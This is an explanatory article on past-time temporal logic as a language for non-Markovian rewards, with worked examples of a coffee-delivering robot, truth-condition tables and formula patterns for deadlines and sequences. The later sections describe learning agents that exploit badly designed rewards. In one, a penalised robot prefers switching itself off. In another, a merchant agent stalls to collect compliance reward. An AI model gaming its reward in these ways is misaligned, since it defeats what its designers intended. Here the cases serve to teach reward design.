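# Past-time temporal logic as a language for non-Markovian rewards

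## What is a non-Markovian reward, and why would anyone want one?

Past-time temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what has happened so far, such as "someone has asked for coffee and nobody has brought any since". Researchers in automated planning, and in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward), use it to write down rewards that depend on the past. These rewards are non-Markovian because in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decision making, a reward can depend only on the current state.

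### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent and its surroundings as a system that is in one of finitely many *states* at every step. The agent chooses an *action*, and the system moves to its next state. Actions can fail, so the model includes *transition probabilities*, where Pr(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of such models, gives the example of an office robot whose attempts to move to the next room might succeed 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leave it where it was. The model also has a reward function R, which gives the agent a number R(s) whenever it is in state s.

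A *policy* assigns an action to each state. To compare two policies one needs a single number for a stream of rewards that may never end, and the usual choice is the *discounted return*,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₙ is the reward at step n and the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 (1 excluded). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 now, 9 at the next step and about 5.9 five steps from now. An agent that collects 10 at every step for ever has a return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so the sum stays finite. Boutilier and his co-authors mention two justifications for discounting: a reward earned early may be worth more because the agent can invest it, or the process may break down at each step with probability 1 − γ. The *value* of a policy is the return one should expect from following it, and an optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state.

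The Markov assumption for transitions is that the present state contains everything in the past that affects what happens next, and for rewards it is that the present state contains everything that determines the reward. The assumption is usually easy to meet for a robot's transitions, since where the robot ends up after rolling forward depends on where it is and hardly at all on how it got there, but it is harder to meet for rewards.

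### A robot that fetches coffee

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), which set up the theory of non-Markovian rewards, gives the example of an office robot that delivers coffee. The designer wants the robot to receive a reward of 1 for delivering coffee that someone requested and 0 for delivering coffee that no one did. Two propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, describe what happens: c is true when someone requests coffee, and d is true when the robot delivers it.

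Suppose that the state records only which of c and d is true now. Here are two possible runs of four steps, each step written as the set of propositions true in it:

- { }, {c}, { }, {d}
- { }, { }, { }, {d}

Both runs end in the same state, where d is true and c is false. The first should earn 1 at its last step and the second 0. But R assigns only one number to that state, so the robot gets the wrong reward in at least one run.

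Gaon and Brafman (2019) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* that a robot that ignores past requests may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort coffee takes. Suppose a requested delivery earns a reward of 1, an unrequested one earns nothing, and three deliveries in ten happen to follow a request. A robot that cannot tell the two kinds apart would estimate an average reward of 0.3 per delivery. If the effort of making coffee carries a penalty of 0.2, delivering constantly would seem best to it, and if the penalty is 0.5, it would seem best never to deliver. A robot that remembered requests would make coffee only when asked, for a net reward of 0.8 or 0.5 per cup.

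In a sense, a reward is non-Markovian because of a poor choice of state. As Boutilier, Dean and Hanks stress, being Markovian is a property of a model, not of the system it describes. Recording the request in the state makes the reward Markovian, and Gaon and Brafman say that this sort of repair is possible in all but pathological cases. The reason to allow non-Markovian rewards anyway is convenience. It is often natural to describe how actions work in terms of where things are now, while what people want from a machine tends to involve what happens over time.

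Bacchus and colleagues consider rewarding a goal only the first time the agent achieves it, or at most once every k steps, so that the agent has no reason to stay in the goal state to collect more reward. They also consider rewarding the agent for answering requests within a deadline. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a health care robot that is rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and penalized if it fails to stop the patient from taking a second one within that time. The same robot might have to visit every room of a ward in a given order. Gaon and Brafman add a reward for serving food only to someone who washed their hands earlier and has done nothing since to dirty them.

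### Rewards and policies over histories

The formal model for these cases is the *non-Markovian reward decision process* (NMRDP). It has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an MDP, but its reward function takes as input the whole *history* ⟨s₀, s₁, …, sₙ⟩, the sequence of states from the start to now. The agent receives R(⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩) at step n. The definition has changed little since 1996. *Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses it except that histories include the agent's actions as well as the states. Transitions are Markovian in both versions, but *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) also lets the effects of actions depend on the past.

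When rewards depend on history, the best action may too, so a policy in an NMRDP maps histories to actions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives an example in a small grid world, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. In one successful run, it starts on square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and then walks down to the office. It moves left from (4, 6) the first time and down the second, so a policy that gives each square a single action cannot follow this route.

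History-dependent policies bring a computational problem. Planners solve ordinary MDPs with *dynamic programming*, which rests on an equation due to Richard Bellman. It says that the best achievable value of a state, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ Pr(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, assuming that the agent takes the best action. An algorithm called value iteration starts from any guess at these values and applies the equation again and again until they settle.

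All this assumes that a state has one value, whatever path led to it. Thiébaux and colleagues give a small NMRDP where this is false. In the starting state, a proposition p is false. Action a makes p true with probability 0.1, and action b does so with probability 0.5. Once p is true, the agent can stay where it is or go back to the start. It receives a reward only the first time p is true. If the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, an agent that has never reached p should keep trying b, and the value of the starting state solves V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × V), which gives about 0.82. For an agent that has reached p and come back, the same state has value 0 because no reward remains. Bellman's equation gives each state a single value, so it cannot represent both.

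A reward function can instead give every history its own value, but a table of these values quickly becomes too large to write out. A system with four states has more than a million histories of ten steps, and if the process has no fixed end, the table is infinite.

### Adding one bit by hand

The usual way out is to turn the NMRDP back into an MDP by adding to the state whatever part of the past the reward needs. For the coffee robot one bit is enough. Call it m, for memory, and let it be 1 at a step if a request was outstanding when the step began. It starts at 0. After each step it changes by a fixed rule:

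- if c was true at the step, m becomes 1;
- if d was true and c was not, m becomes 0;
- if neither was true, m keeps its value.

The reward is now 1 in any state where d is true and m = 1, and 0 everywhere else. That is a function of the enlarged state alone. Here is a run in which the robot delivers one cup that somebody wanted and then one that nobody did:

| Step | True at this step | m | Reward |
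|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | c | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | d | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | d | 0 | 0 |

The bit distinguishes the two deliveries at steps 3 and 4, which used to look identical. Bellman's equation applies again, with a value for each pair of original state and bit, but the number of states doubles. The bit's next value depends only on its current value and what the robot sees, so it adds no uncertainty. A robot that knows its present state can therefore keep the bit up to date as it acts.

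People encoded history in the state by hand before they had a theory of how to do it. In *Process-Oriented Planning and Average-Reward Optimality*, Boutilier and Puterman (1995) modelled an office robot whose state included a variable CR, true while a coffee request was unfulfilled. With five locations, five degrees of tidiness in the laboratory and four yes-or-no variables, including CR, the problem had 400 states. They penalised the robot at every step where CR was true instead of rewarding it for success. They worried that an objective might stay satisfied for many steps, so that a reward attached to it would be given repeatedly for a single achievement, whereas the penalty stops when the request is fulfilled.

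The bit m is a small example of a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a history step by step. A DFA has a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a history if it ends in an accepting state. The machine for the coffee robot has two states, "idle" and "waiting". It starts in "idle", moves to "waiting" when it reads a step with c, moves back when it reads a step with d and without c, and otherwise stays put. If "waiting" is the accepting state, the machine accepts exactly the histories that leave a request outstanding, and the robot earns its reward whenever the machine reads d while in "waiting". Many papers, including Gaon and Brafman's, instead use machines that accept exactly the histories that earn the reward. This requires a third, accepting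 state that the machine enters on a rewarded delivery, and a fourth if a new request can arrive in the same step as the coffee.

### When one bit is not enough

For more complex conditions, what the designer needs to record is often less obvious than it was for coffee. The next table lists several conditions with one workable record for each. The last row comes from *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), in which an office robot delivers mail and doughnuts and has to remember who asked for what.

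| Condition for the reward | What the state must record |
|---|---|
| First time that g is true | Whether g has been true before: one bit |
| Coffee within k steps of a request | Steps since the latest unanswered request, up to k: k + 1 values |
| One pill every eight hours | Time since the last pill: about 480 values if a step lasts a minute |
| Right item to the right person | One bit for each pair of person and item |

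When a task needs several such records, the numbers of their possible values multiply. With two people and two items, the last row needs four bits, or 16 combinations. A robot that had this duty as well as the pill could need over 7,000 versions of every original state, and planning methods that go through the states one by one slow down accordingly. Ordinary planning problems are already large, because n yes-or-no features make 2ⁿ states. So the designer wants a record that is sufficient but small, and Bacchus and colleagues remark in their 1996 paper that finding one takes "considerable cleverness". Keeping the complete history is easier, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is wasteful for a condition like "g has been true at some point", which needs only one bit however long the process runs.

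Handmade records are also easy to get wrong. If the designer of the coffee robot clears m on delivery before checking it to decide the reward, the robot never earns anything, and a planner will correctly compute that making coffee has no value. The mistake can't be detected from the MDP alone, because it is a valid MDP for a reward that nobody intended.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wanted to automate this work. In their approach, the designer writes each condition as a formula in a past-time temporal logic and assigns it a reward. An algorithm then works out what the state has to record.

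## How does a past-time formula say which histories earn a reward?

Past-time linear temporal logic (PLTL) is propositional logic with four extra operators for statements about earlier steps. A formula is true or false of a finite history. The designer attaches a number to the formula, and the agent receives that number as a reward at every step where the formula is true of the history so far.

### The four operators

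The smallest formulas are propositions, such as c (a request) and d (a delivery) from the coffee example. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ"), and these four:

- Y φ, "previously φ": φ was true one step ago.
- O φ, "once φ": φ is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- H φ, "historically φ": φ has been true at every step up to and including now.
- φ S ψ, "φ since ψ": ψ was true at some step, possibly the present one, and φ has been true at every step after it.

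Formulas can also use the usual abbreviations φ ∨ ψ ("or") and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ"). Operators can be nested, so Y O c means that someone had requested coffee by the previous step.

Bacchus and colleagues wrote "previously" as a circle, "once" as a diamond and "historically" as a box. Recent papers tend to use letters. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) uses Y, S, O and H, and its logic, pLTL, also has future operators. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) call the version without future operators PPLTL, which is the same logic as the PLTL that Bacchus and colleagues used in 1996.

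### Exact truth conditions

Let h = ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ be a history, where each s is the set of propositions true at that step, and let hᵢ = ⟨s₀, …, sᵢ⟩ be the part of it up to step i. Write h ⊨ φ for "φ is true of h". The definition in the 1996 paper is:

- h ⊨ p, for a proposition p, if p is in sₙ
- h ⊨ ¬φ if φ is not true of h
- h ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if h ⊨ φ and h ⊨ ψ
- h ⊨ Y φ if n > 0 and hₙ₋₁ ⊨ φ
- h ⊨ O φ if hᵢ ⊨ φ for some i from 0 to n
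- h ⊨ H φ if hᵢ ⊨ φ for every i from 0 to n
- h ⊨ φ S ψ if there is an i ≤ n such that hᵢ ⊨ ψ, and hⱼ ⊨ φ for every j with i < j ≤ n

Each "if" here means "if and only if". A formula without temporal operators depends only on the last state, so it describes the present.

Y and S are enough to define the other two operators, O and H. O φ is the same as ⊤ S φ, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true. H φ is the same as ¬O¬φ, because φ has always been true if it was never false. φ S ψ does not require φ to be true at the step where ψ was true. So if a request and a delivery happen at the same step, ¬d S c ("no delivery since a request") is true there even though d is true.

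In the 1996 definition, O, H and S include the present step, but papers differ on this. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) follows the same convention for S, while *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines H over strictly earlier steps only. The difference changes the meaning of a formula like g ∧ H ¬g. Under the 1996 definition it can never be true, because g would have to be both true and false now. Under the 2025 definition it is true exactly when g holds for the first time. A designer who copied the formula from a paper using the 2025 definition into a planner using the 1996 one would have a reward that the agent can never earn.

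### The first step

At step 0 there is no previous step, and the condition n > 0 makes every formula Y φ false. Bacchus and colleagues point out that Y a and Y ¬a are therefore both false there, although a and ¬a can never both be false. So ¬Y a and Y ¬a are different formulas. Suppose the designer wants to fine the robot for delivering coffee that nobody requested one step earlier, and the robot delivers a cup at step 0. The formula d ∧ ¬Y c is true there, so the robot is fined, but d ∧ Y ¬c is false. The two formulas agree at all later steps.

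H Y a is false for every history, because H covers step 0 and Y a is false there. To express that a held at all earlier steps, one can write ¬Y ¬H a, which is true at step 0 because there are no earlier steps. The combination ¬Y ¬ is called "weak previous" or "weak yesterday". *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) writes it Z, and *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) writes it WY.

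Since Y ⊤ is false at step 0 and true at every later step, ¬Y ⊤ is true only at step 0. De Giacomo and colleagues abbreviate it as "start". It can be used to reward the agent at a fixed time. If Yⁿ stands for n Ys in a row, Yⁿ ¬Y ⊤ is true only at step n. Thiébaux and colleagues give a formula for this purpose with ⊥, which is always false, in place of ⊤. But Y ⊥ is false at every step, so ¬Y ⊥ is true at every step, and by their own truth conditions the agent would receive the reward at step n and at every step after it.

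### The coffee formula step by step

The reward for a requested cup of coffee needs a formula that is true when the robot delivers and a request was outstanding just before. In PLTL this is

d ∧ Y(¬d S c)

The inner part, ¬d S c, means that someone made a request and the robot has not delivered since. The Y is needed because ¬d is false at the step of the delivery. Without the Y, the formula could be true only if someone made a request at that same step.

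One can evaluate a formula containing S at each step without searching the whole history, because φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. So ¬d S c is true at a step if c is true there, or if d is false there and ¬d S c was true at the step before. The table applies this rule to a run of seven steps. The first five steps are the run from the previous section, followed by a second request that the robot answers at once.

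| Step | True at this step | ¬d | ¬d S c | Y(¬d S c) | d ∧ Y(¬d S c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | true | false | false | false |
| 1 | c | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | nothing | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | d | false | false | true | **true** |
| 4 | d | false | false | false | false |
| 5 | c | true | true | false | false |
| 6 | d | false | false | true | **true** |

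At step 1 the request makes ¬d S c true. It stays true at step 2, because there is no delivery, and becomes false at step 3, when the robot delivers. The column for Y(¬d S c) is the preceding column shifted down by one step. The whole formula is true only at steps 3 and 6.

The column for Y(¬d S c) holds the same values as the memory bit m from the handmade solution, and the rule for updating m is the evaluation rule for ¬d S c, written differently.

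Like the bit, the formula behaves in two ways that a designer may not want. If two people request coffee at steps 1 and 2, the first delivery settles both requests and the robot earns nothing for a second cup. To avoid this, the designer would need separate propositions for each person's requests and deliveries. Also, if someone requests coffee at the same step as a delivery, the request stays outstanding and the next cup earns a reward, even if the first cup answered it. The formula d ∧ Y(¬d S (c ∧ ¬d)) ignores such requests. De Giacomo and colleagues use the same device to translate a rule from business process modelling into past-time logic. They write the rule that every a must have a b at the same step or later as ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b)).

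### From formulas to a reward function

Bacchus and colleagues define the reward function of an NMRDP by a finite list of pairs (φᵢ : rᵢ), each a formula with a number. The reward at step n is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true:

R(⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩) = Σ { rᵢ : ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ ⊨ φᵢ }

They call this a *temporally extended reward function*. The numbers can be negative, which makes them penalties. Here is a list for the coffee robot:

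- (d ∧ Y(¬d S c) : 10), a reward for a requested cup;
- (¬d S c : −1), a penalty for each step at which a request is outstanding;
- (d ∧ ¬Y(¬d S c) : −2), a penalty for a cup that nobody requested.

On the seven-step history, the rewards from step 0 to step 6 are 0, −1, −1, 10, −2, −1 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth about 9.0 at step 0. The second pair is close to Boutilier and Puterman's use of a variable for unfulfilled requests, but here the designer does not have to add a variable to the state.

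Ordinary rewards fit this format too. If none of the formulas contains a temporal operator, the reward depends only on the current state. Bacchus and colleagues assume that the rewards are independent and add up, and remark that this is no restriction. For example, if goals f and g are worth 5 each but only 7 together, the designer can write (f : 5), (g : 5) and (f ∧ g : −3). The following year, Bacchus and colleagues used a decision tree instead. Each branching point tests whether a proposition is true now or whether a PLTL formula is true of the history, and each leaf holds a reward. Each history leads to a single leaf, so no rewards have to be added.

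Lists of pairs are still in use. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) defines a "specification-reward pair" as a formula with a scalar weight, although its formulas have future operators.

### Deadlines and sequences

The 1996 paper has a set of formulas for common kinds of request. The simplest is d ∧ O c, which is true at every delivery after the first request, however long ago the request was and however many cups the robot has delivered since. The coffee formula d ∧ Y(¬d S c) is the version for the first delivery only. (The choice between paying for the first achievement and paying for all of them causes trouble well beyond requests.)

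For requests that need a prompt answer, d ∧ Y c is true when the robot delivers exactly one step after a request. Bacchus and colleagues call this *immediate response*. For a deadline of k steps they use O_k c, an abbreviation for

Y c ∨ Y² c ∨ … ∨ Yᵏ c

which is true if c held at one of the previous k steps. Unlike O c, it leaves out the present. The formula d ∧ O_k c is then true at any delivery within k steps of a request. The next table shows where each formula is true on the seven-step history, in which the requests come at steps 1 and 5 and the deliveries at steps 3, 4 and 6.

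| Condition | Formula | True at steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any delivery after a request | d ∧ O c | 3, 4, 6 |
| First delivery after a request | d ∧ Y(¬d S c) | 3, 6 |
| Delivery one step after a request | d ∧ Y c | 6 |
| Delivery within two steps | d ∧ O₂ c | 3, 6 |
| Delivery within three steps | d ∧ O₃ c | 3, 4, 6 |
| First delivery, within three steps | d ∧ O₃ c ∧ Y(¬d S c) | 3, 6 |

With a deadline of three steps, the robot earns a reward at step 4 for the unwanted cup because the request at step 1 still falls within the deadline. Bacchus and colleagues note that their deadline formula allows several rewards for one request and suggest the combination in the last row as a remedy.

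The combined formula still has a gap, which has to do with repeated requests. Suppose someone asks at step 1, gets nothing, asks again at step 5 and receives the coffee at step 6. The formula is true at step 6 because the second request is one step old, so the robot earns the full reward although the person waited five steps. If the deadline should run from the oldest unanswered request, the designer can add the condition

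¬(Y⁴(¬d S c) ∧ ¬O₃ d)

The part in brackets is true if a request was outstanding four steps ago and the robot has delivered nothing in the three steps since. It is true at step 6, so the late cup earns no reward.

A deadline gives the robot no reason to be faster than necessary, apart from discounting. To reward speed, Bacchus and colleagues add up several deadlines:

(d ∧ Y c : r₁), (d ∧ O₂ c : r₂), (d ∧ O₃ c : r₃)

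A delivery one step after the request makes all three formulas true and earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃. A delivery after two steps earns r₂ + r₃, and one after three steps earns r₃. If these rewards should be 10, 5 and 2, working back from the slowest case gives r₃ = 2, r₂ = 5 − 2 = 3 and r₁ = 10 − 5 = 5. On the seven-step history the robot would earn 5 at step 3 and 10 at step 6, but also 2 at step 4 for the unwanted cup. Adding the conjunct Y(¬d S c) to each formula removes that reward.

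Formulas can also describe goals in sequence. If the agent should achieve g₁, then g₂ at the next step and g₃ at the one after, the formula in the 1996 paper is

Y² g₁ ∧ Y g₂ ∧ g₃

Bacchus and colleagues mention that it is straightforward to allow other steps in between. One way is g₃ ∧ Y O(g₂ ∧ Y O g₁), which follows a pattern that De Giacomo and colleagues list. The formula lists the goals in reverse order of time. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ stand for being in three rooms of a hospital ward, the formula is true when the robot is in the third room, was in the second at some earlier step, and was in the first before that. It allows detours, so it is also true at the last step when the robot visits the rooms in the order 1, 3, 2, 3.

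S can also express that a precaution is still in force. The rule from the previous section about serving food only to people with clean hands becomes v ∧ (¬x S w), where v is true when the robot serves someone, w when that person washes their hands, and x when they do something that dirties them. De Giacomo and colleagues give a similar formula for a robot that must stay out of an area once somebody has sanitized it. They also give H(b → Y(¬b S f)), which is true if a passenger has paid a new fare (f) before each time they boarded a bus (b). A reward attached to this formula would never be given again after a single unpaid ride, because H stays false once it is false.

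### Why the formulas concern only the past

Bacchus and colleagues could have taken an existing logic with future operators, such as "eventually" or "until". They chose the past because, in most contexts, "rewards should be earned based on what has actually happened". Suppose the designer wanted to reward the robot at step 1, when the request arrives, on the condition that coffee follows within three steps. At step 1 nobody knows whether it will. If the payment comes at the delivery, everything that decides it has already happened. The truth conditions guarantee this for every PLTL formula, because they never refer to a step after n. So at each step the formulas on the list are definitely true or definitely false, and the reward is a definite number. (Researchers have also found ways to base rewards on future operators, at the price of a more complicated definition of when to pay.)

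Evaluating the formula at each step also takes little memory. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that one can evaluate a PLTL formula from the current state and the truth values, one step earlier, of the subformulas that stand directly after a Y or have the form φ S ψ. The coffee formula requires storing only one truth value, that of ¬d S c. The same problem arises in checking running software for errors, and *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) gives an algorithm that turns a past-time formula into a program for checking it. The program takes time proportional to the length of the run, and its memory use depends only on the size of the formula.

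Bacchus and colleagues say the evidence suggests that PLTL covers "a very large and useful class" of rewards, but they don't claim it can encode all interesting ones. Their evidence is the list of patterns, which they chose and translated themselves, so it shows that the common cases they thought of have short formulas. Some conditions have no PLTL formula, for example that a proposition has been true at every step so far and the number of steps is even.

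## When does a reward formula pay too often or for the wrong thing?

An optimal policy collects as much reward as the formulas allow, whatever the designer intended. Many mistakes arise because the agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula is true. A designer who thinks of "the robot has delivered coffee" as an event may forget that the formula stays true afterwards.

Bacchus and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that even "reward the agent for achieving a goal" has several meanings in a process that goes on indefinitely, and that each needs its own formula. The next table lists five formulas for delivering coffee, each with a reward of 1, and the steps where they are true on the seven-step history (requests at steps 1 and 5, deliveries at steps 3, 4 and 6). The last two columns give the return from the first delivery on, with a discount factor of 0.9, for a robot that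 has received one request. In the first of these columns the robot delivers once and stops, and in the second it delivers at every step from then on.

| Formula | True at steps | Return, one delivery | Return, constant delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 10 |
| O d | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 10 | 10 |
| d ∧ ¬Y O d | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| d ∧ O c | 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 10 |
| d ∧ Y(¬d S c) | 3, 6 | 1 | 1 |

The formula d rewards the agent for the share of time it spends in states where d is true. This suits a condition that should always hold, such as a warm room, better than it suits coffee delivery. O d gives a reward even at step 5, when the robot delivers nothing. It would suit a single act with a lasting benefit, such as fitting a handrail that people use every day. d ∧ ¬Y O d rewards only the first delivery. d ∧ O c rewards every delivery from the first request onward, as if that request were a standing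 order, while under d ∧ Y(¬d S c) each request is an order for one cup.

The formulas d and d ∧ O c are true at the same steps of this history. They differ only if the robot delivers something before the first request, so a designer who checks a formula against a few sample runs can miss the difference.

### What a persistent formula is worth

O d is a *persistent* formula: it stays true once it has become true. Bacchus and colleagues describe it as the more generous way to reward a goal but do not calculate how it affects the agent's choices. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on has a return of 10. Suppose the robot can either deliver coffee or run an errand that earns 5 once, but not both. It should deliver the coffee under (O d : 1), which makes the delivery worth 10, but run the errand under (d ∧ ¬Y O d : 1), which rewards only the first step at which d holds and so makes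 the delivery worth 1.

Even if the robot has time for both tasks, the choice of formula affects which it should do first. Under O d, coffee first gives 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 and the errand first gives 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so coffee should come first. If only the first delivery counts, coffee first gives 5.5 and the errand first gives 5.9, so the errand should come first.

The factor of 10 also depends on the discount factor. It is 100 at γ = 0.99, so a designer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the agent more patient also makes every persistent formula worth ten times as much relative to one-off rewards. Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate how rewards add up with a list that gives 5.2 the first time p is true and 7.3 at every step from the first time q is true. At γ = 0.9, the second reward has a discounted total of 73, compared with 5.2 for the first.

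One repair is to use the first-time formula. Another is to keep O d and multiply its reward by 1 − γ, since (O d : 0.1) has a return of 1. The two repairs are equivalent only if the process never ends. If the agent can end an episode, doing so forfeits the remaining rewards, so it has a reason to delay. In an episode of fixed length, a persistent formula gives more total reward to an agent that achieves the goal early, which may be what the designer wants.

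### Penalties that later conduct cannot change

Persistent penalties cause a different problem because they deter only the first violation. Suppose that x is true when the robot is in a forbidden area, and that the designer writes (O x : −2). From the first entry on, the robot loses 2 at every step whatever it does, or 20 in total, so a second entry adds no penalty. Since actions can fail, the first entry may well be an accident. After it, an optimal policy will cross the area whenever that saves time.

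The penalty can also make stopping the better choice. Suppose the robot can switch itself off and receive 0 from then on, and its remaining work is worth 10. After the first entry, carrying on is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot should switch itself off. Removing the O fixes both faults. With (x : −20), the robot is penalized for each step it spends in the area and receives no penalty after it leaves. The formula x ∧ ¬Y x gives each visit the same penalty, however long it lasts.

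A designer could instead reward good conduct with (H ¬x : 2). At any step exactly one of H ¬x and O x is true, so this pair always gives 2 more than (O x : −2). In a process that never ends, that adds 20 to the return of every policy, so the same policies remain optimal. But if the robot can influence how long the process lasts, the penalty gives it a reason to stop early once it has broken the rule, and the reward gives it a reason to go on as long as possible while it has kept the rule.

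Some designers choose lasting penalties deliberately. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, an agent that violates a safety formula receives a fixed reward, either zero or negative, for the rest of the run. This is meant to keep the agent from getting back to a positive return after an unsafe act, such as a self-driving car running a red light. The drawback is that running a second red light doesn't change the car's reward.

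The effect on second violations comes up in work on *restraining bolts*, which add rewards for temporal-logic formulas to a learning agent that already has its own task. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, and *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted it to social and legal rules. In the second paper's test game, a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. One set of rules fined the merchant 5 for being in a dangerous area, and 120 for failing to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it there. The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area and could choose whether to enter a second, where it could have collected more goods. After 5,000 training episodes, it handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second.

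The fines were attached to formulas of the form "a violation has happened at some point", which stay true after the first violation. So Neufeld and colleagues reset each formula's automaton to its initial state after a violation. They write that without the reset the merchant would have entered the second area, because it would be "punished either way after the first violation". They give no figures for a merchant trained without it. For rules about a single step, like these two, the reset has the same effect as dropping the O from a past-time formula.

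### A merchant that earns more by stalling

Neufeld and colleagues penalized violations because, in their experiments, agents rewarded for compliance had lengthened their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles. For example, the rule that the merchant must not cut wood can be written as a formula about the history so far, H(t → ¬e), where t is true when the merchant is at a tree and e is true when it extracts something. The formula is true at every step until the merchant breaks the rule, including steps with no tree nearby, so a compliant agent can collect more reward by prolonging its run.

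They explain the effect with a small map. The merchant earns 50 for each item it extracts and 100 for each item it sells. It starts in a dangerous area and can do one of three things:

- leave, take only ore and sell it, which takes ten steps;
- leave, take ore and wood and sell both;
- stay, trying in vain to escape, until its injuries reach a limit after 15 attempts, which costs 50.

Let r be the reward at each step for obeying the rule. With γ = 0.9, Neufeld and colleagues calculate that the first option is better than the second only if r is above 103.14, and better than the third only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r satisfies both.

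The first of these numbers is wrong because the calculation subtracts only one payment of r when the merchant cuts the wood. A formula that begins with H stays false after a violation, so the merchant loses all later payments as well. With this corrected, r only has to exceed 22.0, and any value between 22.0 and 59.99 seems to work.

But the merchant has a fourth option, which is to stall for a while and then do the honest job. The job is worth 75.4 at the start, not counting the rewards of r, so delaying it by one step lowers its value by 7.5. The merchant also obeys the rule for one more step, which adds a reward worth 0.9¹⁰ × r, or about 0.35r. Delay is worthwhile if r is above 21.6. Any reward large enough to protect the tree also makes stalling worthwhile, as long as injuries below the limit carry no penalty. So the conclusion of Neufeld and colleagues holds on their example, but with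 a much smaller gap between the two bounds (22.0 and 21.6). In Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, the same researchers make the more general claim that in some scenarios the agent either ignores the rules or procrastinates, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

A fine for each violation does better. With (t ∧ e : −r), a merchant that stalls earns nothing by it, and cutting the wood is unprofitable for every r above 103.14. There is no upper limit, at least on this map. The designer still has to find a large enough number, and *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a later paper by the same three researchers, counts this trial and error as a weakness of their method. (MORL is reinforcement learning with several objectives, and the paper makes each rule a separate objective.)

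### At most one reward every k steps

Sometimes a designer wants to reward a goal repeatedly but not at every step. For this, Bacchus and colleagues suggest the formula d ∧ ¬O_k d, which is true if d is true now and was false at each of the previous k steps. As they say, the agent then earns a reward at most once every k steps. But the formula depends on earlier deliveries, not earlier rewards. With k = 2, it is true at step 3 of the seven-step history. It is false at step 6, even though the last reward was three steps earlier, because a cup was delivered at step 4, and that delivery earned no reward.

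An agent that keeps d true does worse, because it earns the reward only once. Suppose that d means "the room is tidy" and k = 3. A robot that tidies the room and keeps it tidy has a return of 1. A robot that repeatedly lets the room become untidy for three steps and then tidies it earns 1 at every fourth step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 2.9. The formula therefore rewards the robot for letting the room get untidy. It does suit other goals. If d means that a patient has taken a pill, safety depends on how long ago the last pill was, whether or not the robot earned anything for it.

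Thiébaux and colleagues give a slightly different version, which requires d to have been false at each of the previous k steps. These steps must all exist, since Y is false at step 0, so the formula is false throughout the first k steps. A robot that tidies the room in that time and keeps it tidy therefore never earns a reward. With k = 4, the 1996 formula is true at step 3 of the coffee history, while the 2006 formula is not true at any step.

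Bacchus and colleagues also mention d ∧ O_k ¬d, which allows up to k rewards in a row. With k = 3, a robot that keeps the room tidy earns 2.7, but one that makes it untidy for one step in every four earns about 7.9.

The designer probably wants to reward the agent when d is true and the agent has earned no reward in the previous k steps. No PLTL formula expresses this condition. If d were true at every step, the formula would have to be true only at steps 0, k + 1, 2(k + 1) and so on. PLTL can't count steps this way, for the same reason it can't express that the number of steps is even.

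Outside the logic there is an easy solution, which is to add a clock to the state. Let z be a proposition that the clock makes true once every k steps. The formula

d ∧ (z ∨ Y(¬d S (z ∧ ¬d)))

is true at the first step with d in each period of the clock. A robot that keeps the room tidy then earns a reward in every period. Two rewards can still come close together, if the robot achieves d at the end of one period and again at the start of the next.

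### Requests that the agent can cause or prevent

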